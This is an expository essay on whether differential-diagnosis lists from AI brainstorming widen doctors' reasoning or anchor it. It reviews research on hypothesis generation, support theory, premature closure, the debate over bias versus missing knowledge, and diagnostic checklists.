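# Does AI brainstorming help experts reason better, or does it anchor their judgment?

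## How an expert builds and narrows a list of explanations

To diagnose a patient, a doctor lists conditions that could explain the symptoms, gathers facts that tell them apart and settles on one. Doctors call this list the differential diagnosis. Its entries used to come from the doctor's memory, colleagues and books. A doctor can now also ask a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language, and get a dozen possible explanations within seconds.

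A model's list of possible diagnoses may help one doctor and mislead another. Suppose a 22-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with twelve hours of pain in the lower right side of her abdomen. Her last period was four weeks ago. She has appendicitis, but the model lists gastroenteritis (an infection of the stomach and bowel) first and appendicitis fourth. A doctor who had thought only of a kidney infection now sees the correct diagnosis on the list. Another doctor, who had already suspected appendicitis, sees gastroenteritis at the top with a fluent explanation beside it and sends her home.

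AI brainstorming may lead experts to consider explanations they would have missed, or it may lead them to settle on the model's ideas and stop looking. This question arises for anyone who reasons from effects to causes, including engineers tracing faults and doctors diagnosing patients. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where psychologists have studied reasoning experimentally since the 1970s.

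### The first few hypotheses

Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka published the founding work, *Medical Problem Solving*, in 1978. The physicians they studied had one or a very few diagnoses in mind within seconds, based on very little information, according to the summary in Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, explains that each hypothesis predicts further findings that should be present if it is true, and the doctor then looks for them. For example, a doctor who suspects appendicitis presses on the abdomen, while one who suspects an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb, orders a pregnancy test. The first ideas therefore strongly influence which facts the doctor finds.

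Ordinary doctors also form several hypotheses early. In *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice*, a random sample of 37 family physicians and internists did so consistently across 62 encounters with simulated patients. Hausmann, Zulian and colleagues (2016), in *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix*, followed 11 residents through 55 real emergency cases and found that their lists were short, averaging 3.2 suspected diagnoses per case.

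Doctors make many diagnoses without building a list of explanations. Elstein and Schwarz conclude that experienced doctors recognise easy cases by their likeness to an earlier patient or to a general picture of the disease, and test hypotheses deliberately only when they find a case difficult. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* likewise describes most reasoning by family doctors as intuitive. A model's list adds little when the doctor has already recognised the disease correctly. It could matter in hard cases, where the doctor's first few ideas are least reliable. Elstein and Schwarz note that in many complex problems the correct diagnosis is missing from the initial set.

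One explanation for why doctors start with so few hypotheses comes from HyGene (short for "hypothesis generation"), a computer simulation of memory that Thomas and colleagues published in 2008. Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, reduce it to three principles. First, what the doctor observes cues hypotheses from long-term memory. Second, working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, limits how many hypotheses the doctor can consider at once. Third, the doctor judges how likely a hypothesis is by comparing it with the others in working memory. For example, a doctor who suspects bronchitis in a patient who is congested and short of breath will recall alternatives such as asthma and emphysema. An alternative the doctor doesn't recall won't make bronchitis seem less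 likely, even if it fits the symptoms well.

Starting with a few early ideas is efficient, and Elstein and Schwarz think that expert reasoning is very likely right in most cases. But when the first ideas are wrong, the doctor still interprets new facts in light of them. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, point out that doctors may skip an important check, or treat an abnormal finding as normal because it does not fit. This could easily happen in the nine patient cases they wrote for their trial, each of which has one correct diagnosis and a more common rival that explains some of the symptoms. In one case, ovarian cancer looks like irritable bowel syndrome, and in another, a blood clot in the lung looks like a chest infection. Confidence makes the problem worse, as Kourtidis and colleagues found in three online experiments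 with British family doctors. Those who felt sure of their initial diagnosis searched less, read new information with more bias and changed their minds less often.

*Anchoring* means giving early information, or an early answer, more weight than it merits. Suppose a doctor thinks a disease is 20% likely, then gets a positive test result that is six times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, puts the new figure at 60%. An anchored doctor might stop at 40%. Elstein and Schwarz report that doctors do revise too little in case discussions, but also that they give late information more weight than early information.

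*Premature closure* is accepting a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* describes it as a common cause of diagnostic error. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs. The doctor who sent the woman home may have made all three errors. Researchers disagree about how often such errors, rather than a lack of knowledge, cause missed diagnoses.

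Under all of these definitions, a doctor can change their mind because of a model without making a mistake. If the model is often right, its suggestion is evidence, and a doctor who gives it the right amount of weight is reasoning well. The doctor makes a mistake by giving it too much weight or by no longer looking for other explanations.

### Coverage and selection

The set of explanations an expert actually considers is the expert's *hypothesis space*; in medicine it is the differential diagnosis. A doctor who gets the answer right has done two things: put the true explanation into that set, and chosen it over the rest. Call the probability that the true explanation is in the set *coverage*. Call the probability that the doctor chooses it, given that it is there, *selection*. Then

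**P(correct) = coverage × selection**

This is the ordinary rule for the probability that two things both happen. It applies because a doctor cannot choose a diagnosis they never considered.

An invented example shows how building and narrowing a list can conflict. A doctor sees 100 patients. Working alone, she considers about three conditions for each, and the true one is among them for 70 patients. She picks it for 56. A model then gives her ten conditions per patient, and the true one is now on her list for 90. The table shows two versions of what happens next.

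| | True condition considered | True condition chosen | Coverage | Selection | P(correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70 | 56 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| With the list, distracted | 90 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| With the list, not distracted | 90 | 64 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

In the distracted version, she solves 8 of the 20 cases where the list added a right answer she had not considered. But the list also includes many plausible wrong answers, and she chooses one of these in 10 cases that she would have solved alone. She therefore solves two fewer cases overall, even though she considers more explanations.

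In the other version she gains the same 8 and loses none. Selection still falls from 0.80 to 0.71, but no patient is worse off. In the extra cases she had not thought of the true condition herself, so she can be expected to find it harder to recognise. A fall in selection therefore does not prove harm. The measures that matter are the product and, underlying it, the number of patients she would have diagnosed correctly alone but now gets wrong.

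Coverage can also fall if the doctor reads the list instead of thinking of conditions herself, because the ones that only she would have thought of are left out.

The formula simplifies diagnosis by treating it as one final choice. A doctor may think an ectopic pregnancy is unlikely and still test for it, because missing one is so dangerous. A condition can therefore be worth listing even if the doctor would not choose it as the final diagnosis.

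### Why unlisted possibilities count for too little

Putting a condition on the list also changes how likely the other conditions seem. The explanation that psychologists most often use is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) set out in *Support Theory*. On their view people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A person who compares hypothesis A with hypothesis B weighs the strength of the evidence for each, which the theory calls its support, s:

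**P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))**

When B is a catch-all such as "something other than bronchitis", s(B) is lower than the total support its parts get when someone names them one by one. In an invented example using the earlier patient, support is 4 for bronchitis, 3 for asthma, 2 for emphysema and 1 for everything else. If the clinician thinks of only asthma as a rival, bronchitis looks 57% likely (4 out of 7). That drops to 44% if the clinician also remembers emphysema and to 40% if everything is counted, even though nothing about the patient has changed.

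Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on doctors. The woman with abdominal pain comes from their study, where she was a well-known Hollywood actress. They described her to 59 house officers (hospital doctors in training) at Stanford, whom they split at random into two groups. One group gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other group's list also included appendicitis, kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Those three diseases were already part of "none of the above" on the short list, so the totals should have matched. But doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average, while doctors with the long list gave the same possibilities a combined 69%. Most of the difference came from gastroenteritis, which fell from 31% to 16%. If the answers added up to 100%,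 as the instructions required, ectopic pregnancy fell only from about 19% to about 15%.

The longer list may have reminded the doctors of diseases they had forgotten, or it may have made diseases they already had in mind stand out more. A second experiment shows that the effect can occur without forgetting. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University the case of a 67-year-old man with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes that cover every possibility: death in hospital, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, and survival for more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% rather than 100%. The physicians didn't need reminding that a patient might live for five years, but they gave more weight to the outcome they were asked about than to the ones that weren't spelled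 out.

Redelmeier and colleagues grant that asking about an outcome may have contributed to their results by hinting that it was likely, but they doubt that this fully explains them. They asked 149 medical students about the same man, half about his chance of surviving his hospital stay and half about his chance of dying during it. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so asking about an outcome does not by itself inflate the estimate. The Tel Aviv physicians also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, which gave them less reason to take the question as a hint.

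*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers a newer explanation of the same pattern. It proposes that people estimate a probability from a small mental sample and pull the result towards the middle of the scale. Each separate estimate of an unlikely event is then slightly too high, so the total excess grows with the number of options and disappears when there are only two. If this theory is right, part of what looks like neglect of unnamed diseases comes from estimating many small probabilities separately.

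The effect also extends to decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described to 148 students a woman with lupus, on long-term steroids, who had a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% of the students wanted a CT scan of her head. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. Distraction seems to add to the problem. In experiments by Sprenger and colleagues, people overestimated probabilities by more when they were also doing a second task, which is a concern for busy emergency departments.

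These short written cases show that a list changes the probabilities doctors give, but not that it makes them more accurate. The case about the actress had no right answer, so nobody can say whether 16% for gastroenteritis was a better judgment than 31%.

A model's list of diagnoses could improve or worsen a doctor's judgment. The list splits the catch-all category into specific diseases, so neglected ones get the weight they deserve. But any disease the model omits falls into a new "none of the above" category, where the doctor is likely to underestimate its probability. Seeing diagnoses named can also favour the doctor's own first guess. Kourtidis and colleagues saw a tendency, though not a firm result, for doctors who found their own diagnosis among the suggestions to ask for less information and become more certain.

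### What "widening" can mean

The claim that AI widens an expert's thinking can mean four different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

AI brainstorming can lead an expert to consider more hypotheses, but older evidence suggests that a larger number alone doesn't help much. In *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization*, Sprafka (1973) found that it made little difference whether people produced many hypotheses or few, or whether the first came early or late. Gordon, in a dissertation on training advanced medical students to solve diagnostic problems, found no significant link between the scope of the students' early ideas and their accuracy.

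A list can also improve in coverage, meaning that it now includes the true explanation. Coverage is a better goal than length. A list of twenty conditions that omits appendicitis is longer than the doctor's own but doesn't help the woman in the emergency department. When Neufeld, Norman and colleagues (1981) compared people at different stages of medical education, the only measure of their reasoning process that was associated with both training and correct diagnosis was a score for the content of their hypotheses. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* draws the same lesson from this period, that students and experts reasoned in much the same way but the experts had better hypotheses.

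Widening can also mean that the expert spreads probability more evenly over the candidate explanations. Redelmeier and colleagues measured this kind of widening. It helps a doctor who was too sure of a wrong answer, but a doctor who was 90% sure of appendicitis, and right, gains nothing by dropping to 50%.

A group of experts may consider fewer different explanations in total even as each member's own list grows. For example, ten doctors might each consider three conditions for the same patient, and twelve different conditions between them. If all ten then consult the same model, they might each end up considering the same five. Each doctor's list is now longer, but the group has lost seven conditions that someone would otherwise have raised.

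## Why clinicians miss diagnoses: bias or missing knowledge

Whether a model's list of possible diagnoses helps a doctor depends partly on why doctors miss diagnoses. A doctor may know appendicitis well but stop considering it once gastroenteritis seems to fit. In that case, another plausible suggestion may only give her another diagnosis to settle on too early. But if she doesn't know which signs distinguish the two diseases, a model could teach her.

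### How often diagnoses go wrong

*Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025) gives diagnostic error rates of 5.2% for emergency departments, 6.3% for primary care and 7.2% for hospital inpatients. The inpatient figure covers only errors that caused harm. Newman-Toker estimates that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 909,000 people a year in the United States (plausible range 684,000 to 1.17 million).

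That total is an extrapolation. It updates a figure of 795,000 for 2014 that Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues published in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (2023). They multiplied the number of new cases of dangerous vascular diseases, infections and cancers by the share of patients seriously harmed by a missed or late diagnosis (4.4% on average), then scaled the result up to cover all diseases. Error rates are even less certain, because they depend on what counts as an error. Newman-Toker notes that in cancer studies the rate can be under 10% when only long delays count and over 50% when short ones count too.

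In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026), Marx, Hofmann and colleagues reviewed the records of 347 patients in five Swiss hospitals. They found diagnostic errors in 52 patients (15%), 43 of whom came to some harm. In 40 of the 52 cases, the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis or had considered it late. In 26, they had given too much weight to another diagnosis. Many patients fell into both groups, but these counts suggest that failing to think of the correct diagnosis in time is at least as big a problem as choosing badly among the diagnoses considered.

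In one of these cases, a patient arrived with fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and when the patient got worse overnight they suspected a blood clot in the lung. The patient actually had necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys tissue under the skin and needs urgent surgery. We can't tell from the record whether the doctors knew the warning signs but stopped looking once erysipelas seemed to fit, or didn't know how much those signs should count.

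### What reviewers see in hindsight

The idea that doctors stop looking too soon got much of its influence from Graber, Franklin and Gordon's *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005). They collected 100 diagnostic errors by internists (specialists in adult medicine) from autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the cases involved injury, and 33 patients died. They read the records, interviewed the doctors where possible and listed the factors that contributed to each error.

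Most errors had several causes. System problems, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, contributed to 65% of the cases, and errors in the doctors' thinking contributed to 74%. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon. If that is right, most of these doctors knew enough to make the diagnosis but misapplied what they knew.

The problem with this method is that the reviewers already know whether the diagnosis was right. Any doctor who settled on a wrong diagnosis stopped too soon, in the sense that more thought or more tests might have produced the right one, but stopping at the same point looks efficient when the diagnosis is right.

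Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, measured this effect. They gave 37 physicians eight accounts of a doctor working through a case and asked which biases from a list were present. The ending implied that the doctor had been right in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed incorrect.

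They also disagreed about which biases they were seeing. Their agreement scores for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Zwaan and colleagues had recruited them from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they were not novices. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, and agreement might be better on obvious examples of bias. Even so, the result makes it hard to trust any count of how many errors a particular bias has caused, including the count that made premature closure famous. Graber and colleagues based that count on 100 real errors, but their reviewers had to infer the thinking behind them.

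### A distraction placed early or late

An experiment avoids the problem of hindsight because the researchers decide in advance who will see a misleading clue. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates. Each student diagnosed 12 vignettes, or written patient cases. Four had a distracting finding near the beginning, four had one near the end and four had none. Different students saw different versions of each case, so the researchers could compare the same case with and without the distraction.

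One vignette describes a 45-year-old lawyer with upper abdominal pain. He drinks heavily, his liver has an irregular surface, and he has spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, all of which point to cirrhosis (scarring of the liver). He also had surgery for prostate cancer five years ago, and a student who focuses on that may conclude that the cancer has returned.

The students read the patient's history, physical examination and laboratory results on separate screens, and a computer recorded how long they spent on each screen. They then gave the one diagnosis they thought most likely. The accuracy figures below include half marks for partly correct answers.

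| Distracting finding | Accuracy | Errors that matched the distraction | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 13% | 0.49 |
| Early | 11% | 33% | 0.44 |
| Late | 17% | 30% | 0.46 |

The distraction lowered the students' accuracy, and they gave the diagnosis it pointed to more than twice as often. Al Essa and colleagues used reading time to investigate how this happens. Students should take longer over the case if the distraction makes them weigh two diagnoses, and less time if it leads them to settle on one and stop considering others. With an early distraction, they took about 11% less time per word, and about 16% less on the physical examination, which came after the history. With a late distraction, their reading time did not differ significantly from normal.

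This is more direct evidence of premature closure than a case review can give, but it has weaknesses. The researchers told the students to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible, adding that "the first impression is often correct". They acknowledge that this may have made the students more likely to close early. ALQahtani and colleagues (2016) had already found that severe time pressure makes novices less accurate. Fast reading also has other explanations, such as confirmation bias, in which a student keeps considering the case but looks only for facts that support the first idea.

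The evidence that timing matters is also weaker than the table suggests. Accuracy was 11% with an early distraction and 17% with a late one, but this difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in matching errors. Reading time with a late distraction fell between the other two figures. The experiment therefore shows that a misleading clue harms diagnosis wherever it appears, and gives weaker evidence that it does more harm at the start.

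### Knowledge as protection

Many writers on diagnostic error blame biased thinking. They say doctors rely on mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes mislead them. Their remedy is debiasing, which means teaching doctors to recognise these biases, slow down and check themselves, sometimes with a checklist. If they are right, more careful thought should prevent errors even when the doctor learns nothing new about the diseases.

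Experiments give this prediction little support. Ilgen and colleagues (2013) told some medical students and doctors to trust their sense of familiarity and others to search systematically, and found no overall difference in accuracy. Monteiro and colleagues (2015) let residents reconsider cases they had diagnosed quickly. The residents were more likely to go back to the cases they had got wrong, so they had some sense of where their errors were. But they had made errors in half the cases and changed their diagnosis in only 8% of those. Reconsidering a case doesn't help much if the doctor knows no more than the first time.

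The rival explanation is that doctors fall for a misleading clue because they don't know well enough what distinguishes similar diseases. The lawyer's old cancer is less likely to mislead a doctor who knows how strongly an irregular liver and spider-shaped vessels point to cirrhosis. Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt, who have led much of this research, also co-authored the experiment on premature closure. They and their colleagues attribute premature closure to confidence in a wrong idea, and think missing knowledge makes doctors susceptible to it.

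The best test of this explanation is in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020). Availability bias means judging a diagnosis likely because an example comes easily to mind. Ninety-one residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals first spent up to two hours on an exercise, half of them working on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea and half on diseases that cause jaundice. For each case, they listed the findings for and against several diagnoses, marked those that distinguished the diseases, and compared their answers with experts' answers.

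A week later, the researchers showed each resident a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis to bring that disease to mind. The case was one of several in what looked like a separate study, where residents rated how likely a given diagnosis was. The residents then diagnosed six new cases. Three looked like inflammatory bowel disease and three like hepatitis, but all six patients had something else.

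On the cases that resembled the planted disease, residents who had studied that family of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, while those who had studied the other family scored 0.24 and named the planted disease twice as often. On the remaining cases, the residents who had studied those diseases scored 0.41 and the others scored 0.36, a difference that chance could easily explain. The training seems to have helped mainly when residents had to resist a distraction.

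Both groups did the same exercise in comparing diagnoses carefully, so if a better habit of reasoning had protected them, it should have protected them equally. They differed only in which diseases they had studied, which is strong evidence that specific knowledge made the difference. But this was one experiment with written cases, and even the trained residents got most of the diagnoses wrong. Al Essa and colleagues cite two further experiments as showing that bias has no effect on doctors who know the relevant diseases well enough. One is in Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*.

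Other findings fit this explanation. Groves and colleagues (2003) found that family physicians gathered and interpreted data less accurately than residents but produced better hypotheses and were more often right. Newman-Toker reports that doctors miss strokes about 14 times as often when patients come in dizzy as when they come in with weak limbs. Dizziness has many harmless causes, so a doctor needs to know which signs point to a stroke, and general advice to keep an open mind won't teach the doctor those signs.

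Graber and colleagues rarely found faulty knowledge, possibly because reviewers overlook some of it. Reviewers notice when a doctor has never heard of a disease, but when a doctor knows two diseases and is wrong about which findings distinguish them, they may well record the error as poor reasoning. If so, bias and missing knowledge are often two explanations of the same error, and the real disagreement is about how to fix it.

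### When changing one's mind is not a bias

Geoff Norman of McMaster University, who has studied clinical reasoning since the early 1980s, doubts that experiments with distracting findings reveal a bias. In *The stories the data can tell*, a reply to Al Essa and colleagues, Norman (2026) points out that the distracting finding is special only to the experimenters, while the student sees it as one more fact about the patient. The lawyer really did have prostate cancer, and a perfect reasoner who learned this would also think a recurrence more likely.

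An invented case shows how such a reasoner can go wrong. A patient is short of breath, and the doctor thinks a blood clot in the lung and a chest infection are equally likely. The patient took a long flight last week, which is twice as common among patients with clots as among patients with infections, so the odds move to 2 to 1 in favour of a clot, or 67%. The patient also has a feverish child at home, which is four times as common among patients with infections, so the odds become 2 to 4 and the probability of a clot drops to 33%.

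The doctor now thinks an infection is more likely. If this patient has a clot, learning about the feverish child has changed the doctor's answer from right to wrong, just as the distractions did in the experiment. But the doctor has made no mistake in reasoning, because 200 out of 300 patients with the same two facts would have an infection. An experimenter who wants to study errors picks one of the other 100. Lower accuracy on such cases doesn't show that doctors give these clues too much weight in ordinary practice, where most patients with a cough and a feverish child at home do not have a clot.

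Norman's objection addresses the fall in accuracy, but not whether the students changed their minds by the right amount. He used AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of the cirrhosis case and says the result confirmed his prediction, but he gives no probabilities. The lawyer has several strong signs of cirrhosis, and a reasoner who weighed them properly might still have put cirrhosis first. Weighing them properly requires knowing how much more common each sign is in one disease than in the other. Mamede and colleagues taught their residents something close to this, so Norman's objection is consistent with the view that clinicians miss diagnoses because they lack knowledge.

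It fits less well with any effect of order. Bayes's theorem multiplies the odds by a number for each fact, and the result is the same whichever fact comes first. The probability of a clot in the invented case changes like this:

| Order in which the doctor learns the facts | After one fact | After both facts |
|---|---|---|
| Flight, then feverish child | 67% | 33% |
| Feverish child, then flight | 20% | 33% |

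A doctor who takes in both facts ends at 33%, whichever comes first. A doctor who barely reads past the first fact ends near 67% or near 20%, depending on which one it was. An effect of order is therefore a sign that someone has stopped weighing the evidence, as premature closure predicts. Norman accepts that his model produces no difference between early and late distractions, but replies that the difference in the data is small. He has a point about accuracy, since chance could explain that gap. The faster reading after an early distraction is harder to dismiss, because a calculation that uses all the facts does not explain how long someone spends reading them.

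Even reading less can be reasonable. A doctor who is 95% sure after the first page has less to gain from the second, and the students believed that other patients were waiting. Whether it is reasonable depends on how much confidence the evidence justifies. In the invented case, a doctor who puts the chance of a clot at 33% should still test for one, but a doctor who has stopped considering other diagnoses won't. Al Essa and colleagues asked only for the most likely diagnosis, so we can't tell from their results whether students who chose cancer had forgotten about cirrhosis or had ranked it second.

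### What follows for AI suggestions

If biased thinking is the main problem, a model's first suggestion could act like the prostate cancer in the lawyer's history. A doctor who sees "gastroenteritis" at the top of a list before examining the patient may examine her less thoroughly and pay less attention to findings that don't fit. The danger should then depend heavily on timing, and a suggestion should do less harm if it comes after the doctor has gone through all the findings. A longer list wouldn't necessarily help, because a doctor who has already settled on one diagnosis may not seriously consider the others.

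If missing knowledge is the main problem, the content of the suggestion should matter more than its timing. A list of names can remind a doctor of a disease she had forgotten, but Mamede's residents benefited from learning which findings separate similar diseases. A model should therefore help more if it also explains what would distinguish appendicitis from gastroenteritis in this patient. Doctors who know least about the diseases in question, such as trainees or specialists working outside their field, would have the most to gain. They would also be the least able to recognise a wrong suggestion, so they could be harmed the most too.

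A model's suggestion is evidence too, so Norman's argument also applies to it. But unlike a finding about the patient, it is usually based on facts the doctor already has. Suppose the doctor in the invented case has already taken the flight and the feverish child into account, and the model, using only those two facts, suggests a chest infection. If she treats this as a new fact that is three times as common with infections as with clots, the probability of a clot falls from 33% to 14%, even though she has learned nothing new about the patient. The suggestion should change her estimate only to the extent that the model draws on knowledge she lacks or weighs the facts better than she does.

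The two explanations differ most clearly over an experienced doctor who sees a wrong suggestion before reading the chart. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work inspired much of the research on bias, thought that little can improve intuitive judgment without considerable effort. If so, her experience will give her only limited protection. But if Mamede and Schmidt are right, a doctor who knows the diseases involved well should notice the findings that don't fit and reject the suggestion.

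## Checklists: general reminders and lists of named diagnoses

Researchers were trying to widen doctors' thinking with checklists well before doctors could consult a language model. In *Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors* (2011), Ely, Graber and Croskerry borrowed the idea from high-risk professions such as aviation, where checklists had reduced errors. They suggested a general checklist to improve how doctors think, a list of possible diagnoses for each common symptom, and a list of pitfalls in diagnosing particular diseases.

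Zwaan and Staal (2020), in a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, sort checklists into two types. A *process checklist* prompts the doctor to examine her own reasoning, with questions like "what else can it be?" A *content checklist* gives her knowledge about the problem, such as which features to examine or which diagnoses to consider. For the woman with pain in her lower right abdomen, a content checklist could name appendicitis. A model's list of diagnoses is a content checklist written for one patient.

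Trials of the two types of checklist are also relevant to the dispute over whether errors come from bias or missing knowledge, since process checklists address bias and content checklists address missing knowledge.

### Why surgical checklists are a poor guide

Much of the hope for diagnostic checklists came from the success of other checklists in hospitals. The first step on a well-known checklist for preventing infections from central lines (tubes into large veins) is for staff to wash their hands with soap. The widely used surgical checklist begins with confirming the patient's identity.

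Zwaan and Staal point out in their review for AHRQ that these lists prevent errors in carrying out a sound plan. A surgeon who marks the wrong limb through inattention, or a nurse who forgets a step, still knew what to do. In diagnosis, the plan itself is often wrong because the doctor is mistaken about what the patient has. The question "what else can it be?" requires her to find fault with a judgment she has just made, without any hint of what she missed. She can easily check whether she has washed her hands, but not whether the alternatives she considered include the right diagnosis.

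### Reminders to think again

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a process checklist called SLOW. Its letters stand for four prompts: ask whether you are *sure*, *look* at the data for what is missing, consider the *opposite*, and imagine the *worst* case. They gave medical students and doctors ten online cases, each written to trigger a particular bias. Half the participants, chosen at random, had to work through the prompts after each case.

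The SLOW group solved an average of 2.8 of the ten cases and the control group 3.1, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only 76 of the 300 participants gave usable answers, and O'Sullivan and Schofield had wanted about 168, so they could have missed a small benefit. But the 95% confidence interval makes a gain of more than about half a case out of ten unlikely. The checklist also did not slow people down much. The SLOW group took about 25 minutes in total and the control group about 23, which was not a significant difference.

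In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students thought aloud as they worked, and those who used SLOW still felt that it made them more careful and more accurate. Some kept their wrong diagnosis but made a safer plan for the patient, a benefit that a score for diagnosis alone would not measure. The difference between users' impressions and the trial results is a reason not to judge a diagnostic aid by how helpful its users find it.

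Another process checklist, TWED, asks users to consider threats to life or limb, what else could be wrong, the evidence, and their own state, such as tiredness. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* (Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test in which people who used TWED on five cases scored 18.5 out of 50, against 12.5 without it. *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration* (Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning, 2017) reports no benefit in a later test with 88 final-year medical students and ten cases.

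Clinicians in a real clinic may not stop to think when reminded. In *Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting*, clinicians received 135 alerts to pause and reconsider, and responded to 82. They reported taking a new action after 13% of the alerts, but this doesn't show whether any diagnosis improved.

### Guided reflection

Guided reflection is a more demanding way to make doctors reconsider a diagnosis. The doctor writes down her first diagnosis and the findings for and against it, then lists alternatives and does the same for each. Finally, she ranks all the diagnoses and chooses one.

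Early results for guided reflection were good. A 2016 review by Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues, *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, found that it was among the few methods that consistently helped. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* also reports that reflection made first- and second-year residents more accurate.

Two years later, the same research group tested the method and found no benefit. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) gave 186 students four written cases. One group wrote down a first impression. The other two groups used guided reflection, in which one had to list two alternative diagnoses and the other had to list six.

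| Group | First impression correct | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | – | 47% |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 70% | 42% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 72% | 41% |

The final diagnoses of the three groups did not differ significantly. Students who had to list six alternatives listed only three on average, and their lists were hardly more likely to include the correct diagnosis than the shorter lists. Students changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one 40 times and a wrong diagnosis to a correct one 30 times.

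In more than a quarter of the cases, students wrote down the correct diagnosis during reflection, weighed the findings for and against it, and chose something else. They didn't know enough to recognise that it was right. This fits the view that missing knowledge causes many errors, and it suggests that an aid that only adds the right diagnosis to the list may help less than it seems to.

Lambe and colleagues offer two reasons why the earlier studies had better results. Students may reason step by step even when asked for a first impression, so the exercise adds little. The benefit in earlier work also came mainly from complex cases, whereas each of these patients had only one disease. The method takes a lot of time, and according to Henk Schmidt, one of its developers, it works only when the doctor can go back to a written version of the case.

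### Checking an electrocardiogram feature by feature

The best-known success of a content checklist is in reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013), in *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, recruited 15 cardiology fellows with at least eight years' experience of reading ECGs. The fellows read 12 difficult ECGs without help, then reread six of them unaided and the other six with a checklist of features such as heart rate, rhythm and signs of poor blood supply.

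| Second look | Errors before | Errors after | Readings that improved | Readings that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without checklist | 148 | 145 | 8 | 7 |
| With checklist | 134 | 108 | 19 | 4 |

The fellows removed 19% of their errors with the checklist and 2% without it. An unaided second look was about as likely to make a reading worse as to improve it, which again suggests that just thinking harder does little. But everyone did the unaided second look first, and the checklist was used on a different set of ECGs, so practice or the choice of ECGs could explain part of the gap.

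In a later trial, *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) compared both types of checklist with a plain instruction to check carefully and found no significant overall benefit from either. They randomly assigned 61 trainees, 40 of them in their first year after medical school, to one of the three conditions. Each trainee read 20 ECGs, half of which were designed to invite a mistake. Some of these came with a note suggesting a wrong diagnosis, such as "rule out atrial fibrillation" for a patient who didn't have it. Others showed two problems, so a trainee who stopped after finding the first would miss the second.

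The traps worked, and the process checklist did not protect trainees from them, even though it named these biases. Trainees changed only 97 of their 1,220 readings after the second look. Sibbald and colleagues report that these 97 readings averaged 1.87 errors before the change and 1.86 after.

The ECGs in 2013 were harder, so the fellows had more errors to find. They made 1.58 errors per reading, against 0.60 for the experienced trainees in 2019. This can't be the whole explanation, because the first-year trainees in 2019 made 1.52 errors per reading and still gained little. They may have looked at the right features without knowing what those features meant.

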